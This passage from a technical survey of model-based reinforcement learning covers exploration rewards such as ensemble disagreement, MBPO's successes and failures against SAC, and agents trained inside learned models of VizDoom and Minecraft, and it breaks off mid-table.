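As a simpler substitute, Pathak and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next state, each with different initial weights and a different random sample of the agent's data. The reward is the variance of the five predictions. These predictions should differ in unfamiliar places and agree in familiar ones, even when the outcome is random, because all five networks learn to predict the average outcome.

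For any set of models, the average squared error has three parts:

noise + (average prediction − true mean)² + variance between predictions

A reward for disagreement depends only on the variance across the models' predictions. If each model learns the coin's probability of heads from a random resample of 100 flips, that variance is about 0.0025, while the squared error in predicting a flip is still about 0.25.

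However, the variance of a fitted average is roughly σ²/n after n observations, so if one television has ten times the noise variance of another, the agent needs about ten times as many observations before the reward for watching it falls to the same level. With normally distributed noise of known variance, information gain doesn't have this problem, because it is about 1/(2n) nats after n observations at any noise level.

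In one experiment, an image of a handwritten 0 led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a copy of the television maze, the two rewards worked about equally well without the television, but disagreement worked better with it.

Pathak and colleagues also tested the disagreement reward on a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two trained agents also learned differently. The one rewarded for disagreement could calculate how a small change in its action would change the reward, while the other had to discover this by trial and error.

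### Planning towards disagreement

An agent can compute disagreement before it acts because the formula doesn't include the observed next state, which prediction error requires. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) used this property in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* to build Plan2Explore, an agent that plans its exploration. They argue that a model-free explorer tends to return to states that were novel when it found them but no longer are, whereas a planner can seek out states it has never visited.

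Plan2Explore is based on Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It trains the world model on all the data collected so far.
2. It trains five small networks to predict features of the next image from the model's current state and an action.
3. It trains an exploration policy on imagined rollouts, where the reward at each step is the variance of the five predictions.
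4. It follows this policy in the real environment and adds the results to its data.

Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from information gain. If every network assumes the same fixed amount of noise, the second term in the formula for information gain is constant, so information gain depends only on total uncertainty. Total uncertainty is greatest when the five predictions are far apart, and their variance is an easy measure of this spread.

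After exploring without a task, the agent receives one as a reward function. It uses this function to label its stored data with rewards, then trains a new policy entirely inside the world model. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 on simulated control tasks after 3.5 million steps. A separate column covers the eight tasks used to test a comparison agent that could plan only one step beyond its stored data.

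| Source of the data | Eight tasks | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 637 | 564 |
| Prediction error as reward | 442 | 489 |
| Disagreement, one step ahead | 227 | – |
| Random actions | 218 | 342 |
| Dreamer with task rewards throughout | 702 | 695 |

The agent that planned one step ahead did barely better than random actions, even though it used the same reward as Plan2Explore. This suggests that planning further ahead accounts for much of the advantage. Sekar and colleagues compare the one-step agent to a Q-learner, but none of the agents was fully model-free. The agent rewarded for prediction error also trained inside Dreamer, and it beat Plan2Explore on eight of the 20 tasks. The tasks had no television or other added noise, so the results are better evidence that planning helps than that Plan2Explore resists distraction.

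In another test, with a simulated cheetah, Dreamer collected its data while learning to run forwards, and policies trained in its model couldn't run backwards or do flips. Policies trained in Plan2Explore's model could do all of these. A learned model that is good enough for the task that produced its data can therefore fail on a slightly different one.

### Relying on the model where it is least reliable

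This method is circular. To plan a route to a place it has little data on, the agent has to predict what will happen along the way, and its predictions become less reliable as it gets closer. It may even head for a state that can't exist, because the networks will probably disagree about anything unlike their training data.

A failed exploration plan does less harm than a failed task plan, at least where mistakes aren't dangerous. The agent ends up somewhere the model didn't predict, and the new data help correct the model. R-max corrects itself in a similar way when an unfamiliar action turns out to be worse than it assumed. But rewarding disagreement works only if the networks disagree where they are wrong.

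Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested that assumption in a simulator where a small disc pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three networks to predict how the scene would change, using features from a fixed image encoder. For predictions one step ahead, disagreement between the networks had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position. By the fifteenth step of an imagined rollout, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. They also cite Berger and colleagues, who found that long rollouts in recurrent world models similar to Dreamer's drifted back towards familiar states, so disagreement shrank while the predictions became less accurate. Khan and Šiljak didn't see this drift in their own model.

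Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a lamp in the corridor is on when the agent arrives from the left and off when it arrives from the right, but the models don't receive the direction. After enough visits from both sides, all five models will predict about 0.5. They will agree, so the reward will be close to zero, although a model that received the direction could predict the lamp perfectly. In the formula for squared error, this mistake is in the middle term, which disagreement doesn't measure.

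Something similar happened when Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its previous level, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement to 1.13 times. The networks saw three successive frames but made almost no use of the block's movement between them, where a slippery floor would show up. Adding more networks of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help.

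They didn't test exploration, and they trained their networks for only about 5% as many steps as the published model the networks were based on. Still, an agent rewarded for this kind of disagreement would have had less reason to investigate the slippery floor than the ordinary floor.

### Which remedy copes best with noise?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, rewarding disagreement between models worked better when there was little noise, or when the agent planned in a learned model. When noise was strong and the agent had only one model, it worked better to reward prediction error minus an estimate of the error the agent should expect.

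In the half-random grid, Bhaskara and Wang compared only rewards that need a single world model, which excluded ensembles. Their own method had the lowest final error on the learnable cells, 1.86, and would have reached 1.74 if it had known the true noise level. Random movement had an error of 2.35, compared with 2.94 for one-step learning progress. Random movement is unusually effective in this grid because no walls keep the agent out of the learnable half.

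Hou and colleagues compared learning progress with disagreement in a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
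|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Disagreement clearly did better than learning progress without noise. With noise, learning progress had a small lead, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. In a 3D maze, learning progress reached more places than any other method when there was a flickering wall or an action that brought up random photographs. Without these distractions, a method based on how long it takes to get from one state to another did slightly better.

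*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) improves on Plan2Explore by accounting for repetition within a plan. Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so it can receive the full reward many times for investigating the same uncertainty. CIG subtracts whatever the earlier steps would already have revealed. For the second step of a plan, its reward is

log( K₂₂ + c − K₁₂²/(K₁₁ + c) )

where K₁₁ and K₂₂ are the disagreements at the two steps, K₁₂ measures how similar the patterns of disagreement are, and c is an estimate of the noise. With K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 1 and c = 0.1, the quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 if the two steps are unrelated, but only 0.19 if they would reveal the same thing.

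Joseph and colleagues tested seven rewards in the same Dreamer-based agent, but did not test learning progress. In three grid-world puzzles with a random distractor that the agent could trigger, CIG and Plan2Explore kept solving the puzzles throughout training, while methods without an ensemble almost never solved them. Without the distractor, CIG solved one puzzle about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. A method that rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states solved another about twice as often as CIG, but it was among the methods that almost never succeeded with the distractor present.

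## Simulated robots trained with and without model-generated data

When an exploring agent relies on a bad prediction, it at least collects data that improve the model. An agent that trains on predictions as if they were real experience is more vulnerable, because it learns the model's errors as part of its policy. The harm is hard to measure by comparing model-based agents with model-free ones, since they usually differ in many other ways. Two algorithms for controlling simulated robots allow a cleaner comparison. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is model-free, and Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) is SAC with training data from a learned model. MBPO learned up to ten times as fast as SAC on one popular set of tasks, but learned nothing on several very similar tasks.

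### Averaging plans over the model's uncertainty

MBPO's model comes from earlier work on learning with very little data. A robot that plans with a single fitted model can choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, reduced this risk by accounting for the model's uncertainty. Like the pendulum agent that sought empowerment, PILCO learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, but it passes a whole probability distribution to the next step instead of only the mean. The distribution is wider where data are scarce. PILCO then chooses the policy that performs best on average over these distributions, so a policy that works only if one doubtful prediction is right scores poorly. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience.

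PILCO treats the model's uncertainty as fresh noise at every step, which can understate the uncertainty in its predictions. Suppose a robot drifts by an unknown constant amount per step, and the standard deviation of the estimated drift is 0.1. After 25 steps, the standard deviation of the robot's predicted position should be 2.5, because the same error recurs at every step. Treating the errors as independent, as PILCO does, would give 0.5, because independent errors partly cancel.

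Gaussian processes also become slow with many data points, and they represent sudden changes, such as a foot hitting the ground, poorly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced them with an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state, so the ensemble captures aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

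The PETS algorithm scores a sequence of actions by simulating 20 copies of the robot and averaging their rewards. In one version, each copy keeps the same network throughout the rollout, so an error in that network recurs at every step, like the unknown drift. PETS tries many sequences and concentrates its search around the best ones. It carries out only the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again from wherever the robot ends up.

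On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as SAC and 1/125 as much as PPO, a popular policy gradient method. It matched PPO's final performance within 100 trials on all four test tasks. But the learning curves plot the best reward so far, so any later decline would not appear. Ensembles of networks that predicted a variance generally did best, and a single network that did not predict a variance did worst. How uncertainty was carried from step to step made little difference, so most of the benefit probably came from a better model.

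### How errors grow over a rollout

The simulation lemma measures model error by total variation distance, which works poorly for robots because their states are continuous. If a joint's true angle is 0.50 and the model predicts exactly 0.51, the two outcomes don't overlap and the distance is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 50. It is more useful to measure how far the predicted state is from the true one.

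Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the error of a long prediction depends on the model's one-step error and on its Lipschitz constant, L. This is the largest factor by which one step of the model can increase the distance between two states. Let ε be the largest one-step error. After one step, the prediction is off by at most ε. The model then starts the second step from a slightly wrong state, which multiplies the existing error by up to L and adds a new error of up to ε. After H steps, the total is at most

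ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

With L = 1, the sum is simply εH. The table shows this limit for ε = 0.01.

| L | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 11.6 |

If L is below 1, as in a system that settles down by itself, the error levels off. When a robot has to keep its balance, small differences in posture grow, so L is above 1. At L = 1.1, halving the one-step error only reduces the limit on the error after 50 steps from 11.6 to 5.8, but stopping after five steps reduces it to 0.06. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) instead proposes a model that predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, so it never uses its own predictions as input.

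### What MBPO adds to SAC

SAC stores all of the robot's transitions in a replay buffer and trains two kinds of network on random batches from it. The critic estimates Q-values, much as Q-learning does. The actor is the policy, which learns to choose actions with high Q-values while staying random enough to explore.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, kept this procedure but trained the actor and critic mostly on predicted transitions. MBPO works as follows:

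1. It trains seven networks on the real transitions to predict the next state and the reward, each with a mean and a variance.
2. The robot takes one real step with its current policy and stores the result.
3. MBPO picks 400 stored states at random. From each, it runs the current policy in the model for k steps, using a randomly chosen network for each prediction, and stores the predicted transitions.
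4. It updates the actor and critic 20 to 40 times.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and from time to time MBPO retrains the model on the enlarged data.

Many earlier methods started their rollouts at the beginning of the task. To learn about the end of a 1,000-step task, they had to predict 1,000 steps ahead, so researchers often tested them on shortened tasks. MBPO starts its rollouts from stored states from all stages of the task, so even one-step rollouts cover the whole task. Each rollout also begins without accumulated error.

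The predicted transitions show what would happen if the robot followed its current policy, whereas many of the stored actions come from older, worse policies. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues consider this an important advantage in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), but they point out that longer rollouts can take the predicted data further from the real data.

### A rule for the length of a rollout

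Janner and colleagues derived a bound that expresses this trade-off. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and ε′ the model's error in the states that the current policy visits. If rewards are at most R, the real return is at least the return predicted with k-step rollouts minus

2R × [ γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε′/(1 − γ) ]

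The first two terms come from starting rollouts in states that an older policy reached, and they shrink as the rollouts get longer. The third comes from model error and grows with the rollout length k.

The bracket for k steps exceeds the bracket for k + 1 steps by (γᵏε_π − ε′)/(1 − γ), so one more step improves the bound only if ε′ is smaller than γᵏε_π. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps. If ε′ is above 0.1, the model's error is larger than the change in policy, and the best length is zero.

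ε′ is unknown in advance because the model has trained only on data from older policies. In the worst case, it is the error on those data plus 2ε_π. That is always more than ε_π, so under the cautious version of the bound, it is best never to use the model. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grew in practice by training a model on one policy's data, continuing to improve the policy, and testing the model on each new version. The error rose more slowly when the model had more data, which suggested that the worst case was too pessimistic and that short rollouts could be worthwhile.

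The justification for MBPO therefore depends on a measurement in particular environments as well as on the theorem. The bound is also far too loose to guarantee anything about a particular policy. With the numbers above and R = 1, it allows a gap of about 2,000, although no policy can have a return above 100.

### Success in Gym

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of tasks. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC after three million. MBPO needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on the one-legged Hopper and 40 minutes on the two-legged Walker2d.

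MBPO uses less data than SAC but more computation. At 20 to 40 updates per step, MBPO makes 6 to 12 million updates over 300,000 steps. SAC normally makes one update per step, so its three million steps require three million updates. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) puts the increase at 2.5 to 5 times, not counting the large number of model rollouts.

MBPO's extra updates alone don't explain its faster learning. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC as many updates per step as MBPO on Hopper, but no model data, it learned only slightly faster than before. The best schedule for MBPO increased the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Predictions 200 steps ahead were still fairly accurate, but training on them worked less well than training on shorter rollouts, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful.

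The experiments also checked for model exploitation. On Hopper, the trained policy's returns in the model correlated strongly with its real returns, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. The underestimates seemed reassuring, because exploitation depends on overestimates, but severe underestimates can also stop an agent from learning.

### Failure on similar robots

The DeepMind Control Suite is another standard collection of tasks. Like the Gym tasks, it uses the MuJoCo physics engine, and it has many of the same kinds of robot. By late 2024, other papers had cited MBPO about a thousand times, but only two studies had reported testing it on the Control Suite. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, partly blame the computing time such experiments take. They estimate that six runs on each of six tasks would have taken 104 days on one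 graphics processor with the original software. Their own version took about four days.

Rollouts were one step long, so errors could not compound. MBPO consistently outperformed SAC on six Gym tasks, as it had in the original experiments. But on six of 15 tasks from the Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a policy with random initial weights, although SAC learned with the same settings. On the other nine, MBPO learned more slowly than SAC or at about the same rate. ALM, another algorithm that trains on model-generated data, failed on the same six Control Suite tasks but performed well when trained without the generated data.

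The model's accuracy was measured as the size of its one-step error divided by the size of the true outcome. This ratio fell well below 25% in all six Gym tasks. In the six tasks where MBPO failed, it stayed above 25%, and for the hopper it was above 100%, which is what a model that predicted zero for everything would score. These errors were on the model's own training data, so a failure to generalise can't explain them.

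Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also varied the share of predicted transitions in MBPO's training batches. MBPO is identical to SAC when the share is zero, and the usual share is 95%. On the two tasks they tested, making a hopper and a humanoid stand up, returns fell as the share rose. For the humanoid, even a small share severely reduced returns.

They tried several remedies:

| Change to MBPO | Result |
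|---|---|
| Use the simulator itself as a perfect one-step model | Learned in tasks where it had failed, but did not consistently beat SAC in four of six |
| Limit the critic's output with layer normalisation | Less extreme Q-values, but no consistent advantage over SAC |
| Reset the model's networks periodically | No noticeable effect |
| Reset the actor and critic periodically | Helped in three failing tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks |
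| Try 174 combinations of other settings on two tasks | No consistent improvement |

They concluded that the gap between the two collections was "fundamental" and that modern techniques could not close it. Dreamer, a method of this kind, does very well in the Control Suite, so they did not claim that all such methods must fail there.

They could not attribute the failure to any one difference between the collections. Control Suite rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, whereas Gym rewards have no common scale. Gym usually ends an episode when the robot falls, but the Control Suite does not. When Voelcker and colleagues removed this rule from Gym's Hopper, MBPO stopped working there too, but ALM still learned. The humanoids and hoppers also have different joint stiffness or damping, and the simulators advance time in different ways.

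### A diagnosis and a repair

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil revised this conclusion within months. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (October 2025, later revised), they traced most of the failures to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. To study the model separately, they recorded data from successful SAC agents and gradually fed it to MBPO's networks. This gave the model good data even on tasks where MBPO itself would never have collected any.

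The main problem was predicting the reward. Each network predicts the reward and all the state variables together, and is trained to minimise their combined error. If a joint's velocity typically changes by 10 per step and the reward varies by 0.1, a 10% error in the velocity change adds 1 to a squared-error loss, while an error as large as the reward's entire range adds only 0.01. Training therefore does little to improve the reward predictions. In the humanoid task, the network predicted rewards close to zero for states where the real rewards were much higher.

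Most of the critic's training data came from the model, so the critic learned to predict low returns whatever the robot did. Some of its estimates fell to around minus 100 million. The rewards in these tasks are never negative, and with γ = 0.99 their discounted sum can't exceed 100. An actor that follows such a critic isn't steered towards good behaviour, so the robot rarely reaches good states, and the model gets few examples of high rewards.

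Rescaling every target to the same typical size fixed the reward predictions. The humanoid began to learn, but still did worse than with SAC.

The second problem was that the networks predicted the change in each state variable instead of its next value. This is common practice because most variables change little in one step, so training can focus on what does change. In the humanoid task, however, the networks predicted large variances for these changes. MBPO samples its predicted states from the resulting distributions, so the training data were very noisy. Predicting the next state directly gave much lower variances.

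That comparison of variances may exaggerate the difference. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 1 but changes by only about 0.1 per step, a prediction error of 0.05 becomes 0.5 when the model predicts the rescaled change, but stays 0.05 when it predicts the angle. The same physical error would then produce variances that differ by a factor of 100. Training results are better evidence. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested every combination of the two changes on seven failing tasks, one more than in their first count. Rescaling alone gave modest gains, and direct prediction alone gave almost none. Together, they allowed MBPO to beat SAC on five of the seven tasks, all with humanoids or four-legged robots. The repaired version also matched the original MBPO on the six Gym tasks.

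The 174 combinations in the first paper could not have revealed this because they varied settings such as network size, learning rate and how often the model trained, but not how MBPO defined the targets.

The two hopper tasks remained unsolved. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect that the hopper's touch sensors are the cause. The sensor readings jump when the foot lands, and a normal distribution can't represent such jumps well. Without these readings, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at making the hopper stand but not at making it hop. The touch sensors are probably not the whole explanation, because MBPO also did worse than SAC on the hopper in the first paper's test with a perfect model, which predicts the sensors exactly.

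### Why uncertainty filters didn't help

Some successors to MBPO discard predictions with high uncertainty. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two of them on making the humanoid stand. One, M2AC, kept the half of the predicted transitions on which the networks agreed most and reduced their rewards in proportion to the remaining disagreement, a penalty much like those used when an agent can't collect more data. The other, Frauenknecht and colleagues' MACURA, rejected every prediction whose uncertainty was above a threshold. It could reject all of them, leaving the agent to train on real data alone.

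Neither improved on a random policy until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the underlying model, probably because all the networks shared the same fault, like those tested on the slippery floor. If the loss puts little weight on reward errors, the networks will all predict rewards near zero and agree with one another. In addition, MACURA's measure, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil define it, compares only the predicted next states, so it would not detect a fault in the rewards even if the networks disagreed about them.

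The test shows that filters can pass predictions that ruin a policy. Comparing predicted and real rewards on stored transitions would have exposed this fault more directly. The test covered one task with one-step rollouts, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not tune the filters extensively, so it doesn't show that filters are useless.

### Replayed experience as an alternative

SAC's replay buffer can serve as a kind of model, since it returns the next state and reward that really followed a stored state and action. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argue that if a learned model only generates transitions from stored states for an otherwise model-free method, it should rarely do better than replaying the real transitions. A model that reproduced every stored transition perfectly would give the same updates as replay.

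MBPO uses its learned model to predict what would follow from actions that the robot didn't take in states it visited. A replay buffer doesn't contain these outcomes, but the model's predictions may be wrong.

Training on predicted outcomes can also be unstable. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with two states in which every reward is zero, so the true values are zero too. The agent learns a single number, w, and estimates the value of state 1 as w and of state 2 as 2w. Suppose it updates only state 1, and the model predicts that state 2 always follows. With γ = 0.99, the target for state 1 is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is higher than the current estimate, so w increases, and the target increases with it. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1, w passes 100 within 50 updates.

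Replaying complete episodes at random prevents this, because the agent then updates every state it reaches, and updates to state 2 would pull w back down. Even a perfect model can lead to states that are rare or absent in the buffer. If the true probability of each next state is one half, w still diverges when state 1 makes up more than about 68% of the states the agent updates. MBPO starts from stored states but predicts where its newer policy would lead, so such a mismatch may help explain why a perfect model didn't consistently beat SAC.

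Van Hasselt and colleagues tested their argument on 26 Atari games. SimPLe, which trains inside a learned video model, had recently learned these games from about 100,000 interactions each. It looked far more efficient than Rainbow, a Q-learning method that uses replay, but the original comparison used Rainbow settings meant for 50 million interactions. Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow replay more often, start learning sooner and use rewards from more steps in each target. Rainbow then matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead after 100,000. It did better in 17 of the 26 games, using 3.2 million replayed transitions where SimPLe used 15.2 million predicted ones. According to *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021), the final published version of the SimPLe paper reported the best scores for SimPLe in half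 the games, so the ranking depends partly on the versions compared.

They suggest two better uses for a model. One is to choose actions, because acting on a wrong prediction produces data that correct it. The other is to predict backwards, from a real state to states that could have led to it. An error then changes the value of an imaginary state, which does less harm than changing the value of a real one. In a small grid world, learning was faster with backward than with forward prediction, although replay was slightly better than backward prediction late in training when moves were deterministic.

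### How the comparison stands in 2026

The proofs for linear control and small tables show that a correct model can save a lot of data. The robot experiments are consistent with these proofs, because MBPO failed where its model was badly wrong. The experiments also show that such failures can occur in ordinary tasks and go unnoticed for years.

With its model repaired, MBPO beats ordinary SAC on most of the tasks it used to fail. However, SAC with periodic resets is a stronger baseline. In 2019, extra updates on replayed data did little for SAC, but resets now let it benefit from more of them. In the first paper, SAC with resets did better than MBPO with resets on most tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compare the repaired MBPO only with SAC without resets, so it is still unclear how much of its advantage would remain against SAC with resets.

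Comparisons of other methods are also inconclusive. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite a comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues in which MR.Q, a method described as model-free, had the best overall results in continuous control, though another model-free method did better in Gym. Dreamer beat MR.Q on Atari games, but with a network 40 times as large.

You can't tell from these averages whether generated data will help with a new robot. But MBPO makes this easy to test, because it becomes SAC when the share of generated data is set to zero. If returns rise as that share falls, the model is doing more harm than good.

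## Agents trained inside a learned game: from VizDoom to Minecraft

MBPO kept its rollouts short and included some real experience in every training batch. Other agents learn to act entirely from predictions, by playing a learned copy of a game. They therefore learn to win under the copy's rules, including any that are errors.

### Dodging fireballs in a dream

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same name), trained such an agent on a task from VizDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom for AI research. The agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. It scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

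The agent had three parts. The first, V, compressed each image into a code of 64 numbers. The second, M, was a recurrent network that used its memory of earlier steps to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. The third, C, was a tiny controller with 1,088 weights that chose an action from the current code and M's memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained V and M on them. They then let C play inside M, which they called a dream. C chose an action, M predicted the next code, and C responded to it, without images or contact with the real game. They trained C with an evolution strategy, trying many slightly different controllers and moving towards the ones that survived longest.

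In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the dream monsters from firing during some rollouts. It could also make fireballs vanish as they formed by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. M had learned only from random play, so it was unreliable in situations that random players rarely reach. The controller could also read M's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the internal state of the game engine, and this made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model.

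### Why a more random dream worked better

M predicts several possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the next step in the dream is drawn at random from them. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose M gives a monster a 10% chance of firing. At τ = 0.5 the chance falls to 1.2%, and at τ = 0.1 to about three in ten billion. At τ = 1.15 it rises to 13%.

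Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives average survival times and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
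| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller got a nearly perfect score, so the scores could not be used to select good controllers. The trained controller did no better than random play in the real game.

At higher temperatures the monsters fired, and the fireballs moved less predictably. This makes any trick that depends on steering M into a particular state unreliable, but avoiding fireballs still helps. The extra randomness made the dream harder than the real game, though it didn't make the model more accurate. At τ = 1.15 the agent survived longer in the real game than in the dream. At τ = 1.30 the dream was so hard that the agent learned less from it.

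Ha and Schmidhuber had to test controllers in the real game to find the best temperature, because the controller with the highest dream score had the lowest real score.

### How Dreamer changed the method

Random play reaches only a small part of a complicated game, so Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds of playing the real game, retraining the model and retraining the controller. Dreamer, the agent used in several of the exploration experiments, repeats these steps continuously. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its third version, DreamerV3.

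DreamerV3 also compresses images into codes, but it trains compression and prediction together. One part of the training adjusts the predicted code to match the code of the image that actually follows. Another, with a tenth of the weight, makes the codes easier to predict. A model could satisfy both by putting no information in the codes. To prevent this, the training applies no penalty to mismatches below a small threshold and requires the codes to contain enough detail to reconstruct the image.

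The second change was to rely on learned values for the distant future. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, but it imagines only 16 steps at a time. A critic estimates the value of everything after that. If every step gave the same reward, the first 16 would account for less than 5% of the total value. A bad model can still mislead the agent, because the critic also learns mainly from imagined rollouts. DreamerV3 trains the critic on replayed real rewards as well, but at 0.3 times the weight.

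The third change was that the agent keeps playing the real game during training to collect fresh data. If it learns a trick that works only in the model, the trick will fail in its next real games, and the model then trains on those games.

Neglecting small rewards stopped MBPO from learning. DreamerV3 also avoids this problem. It predicts probabilities over a fixed range of reward values, so the strength of the training signal does not depend on the size of the rewards. This may help explain why Dreamer does well in the Control Suite.

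### What DreamerV3 achieved

Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 beat the model-free method PPO in each of eight groups of tasks, which together contain more than 150 tasks. In one group of 3D environments, it beat two specialised agents with about a tenth of their experience, though their designers weren't trying to save data.

DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. To get a diamond, players must obtain a series of 12 items, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 no human examples, but every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. None of the other algorithms they tested found one.

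*TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the diamond task only occasionally, and suggests that it may lack long-term memory. DreamerV3's developers had also made the game easier by letting the agent break a block without holding down a key for a long time, and make a tool with a single command instead of using the mouse in a menu.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game until the final test. A robot might have to learn this way if letting it practise were too dangerous.

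A large network first learned to predict video from mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. Finally, the policy practised inside the model, starting from recorded situations.

Because no new data could expose the model's mistakes, the design had to limit their effect. A penalty kept the policy close to one that imitated human players, which kept it near situations the recordings covered. Half of the training data came from recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks, but the model learned to predict video only from the other half, which was sampled without regard to success. A model trained mostly on successes might predict success too readily. The policy update also used only whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues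 chose this rule to balance the tasks, but it should also stop a few unrealistically high predictions from dominating the update.

In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It obtained diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model trained on far more data, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in the model made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful than its own policy before the third phase, and it helped most with the hardest items. This comparison with the earlier policy is the best test of practice in the model.

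The 0.7% can't be compared directly with DreamerV3's result. Dreamer 4 used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and couldn't practise in the real game, but it received a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to the diamond.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes become unclear or change. The test also doesn't show how accurate the model stays under a policy trained to maximise predicted reward, which may find mistakes that a person trying to build a wall doesn't search for.

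### Imagined walking on a slippery floor

A model can produce convincing motion without representing the forces behind it. *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in a DreamerV3 model of a simulated two-legged walker.

At each step, they predicted the height and vertical speed of the walker's body by assuming that it kept moving at the same speed. They then measured the squared difference between this prediction and the next state. Real walking produces some difference, because gravity and contact with the ground change the body's speed. They compared imagined and real rollouts under the same policy.

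| Length of rollout | Real physics | Imagined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 0.000042 | 0.0077 | about 180 |
| 64 steps | 0.000086 | 0.0026 | about 30 |

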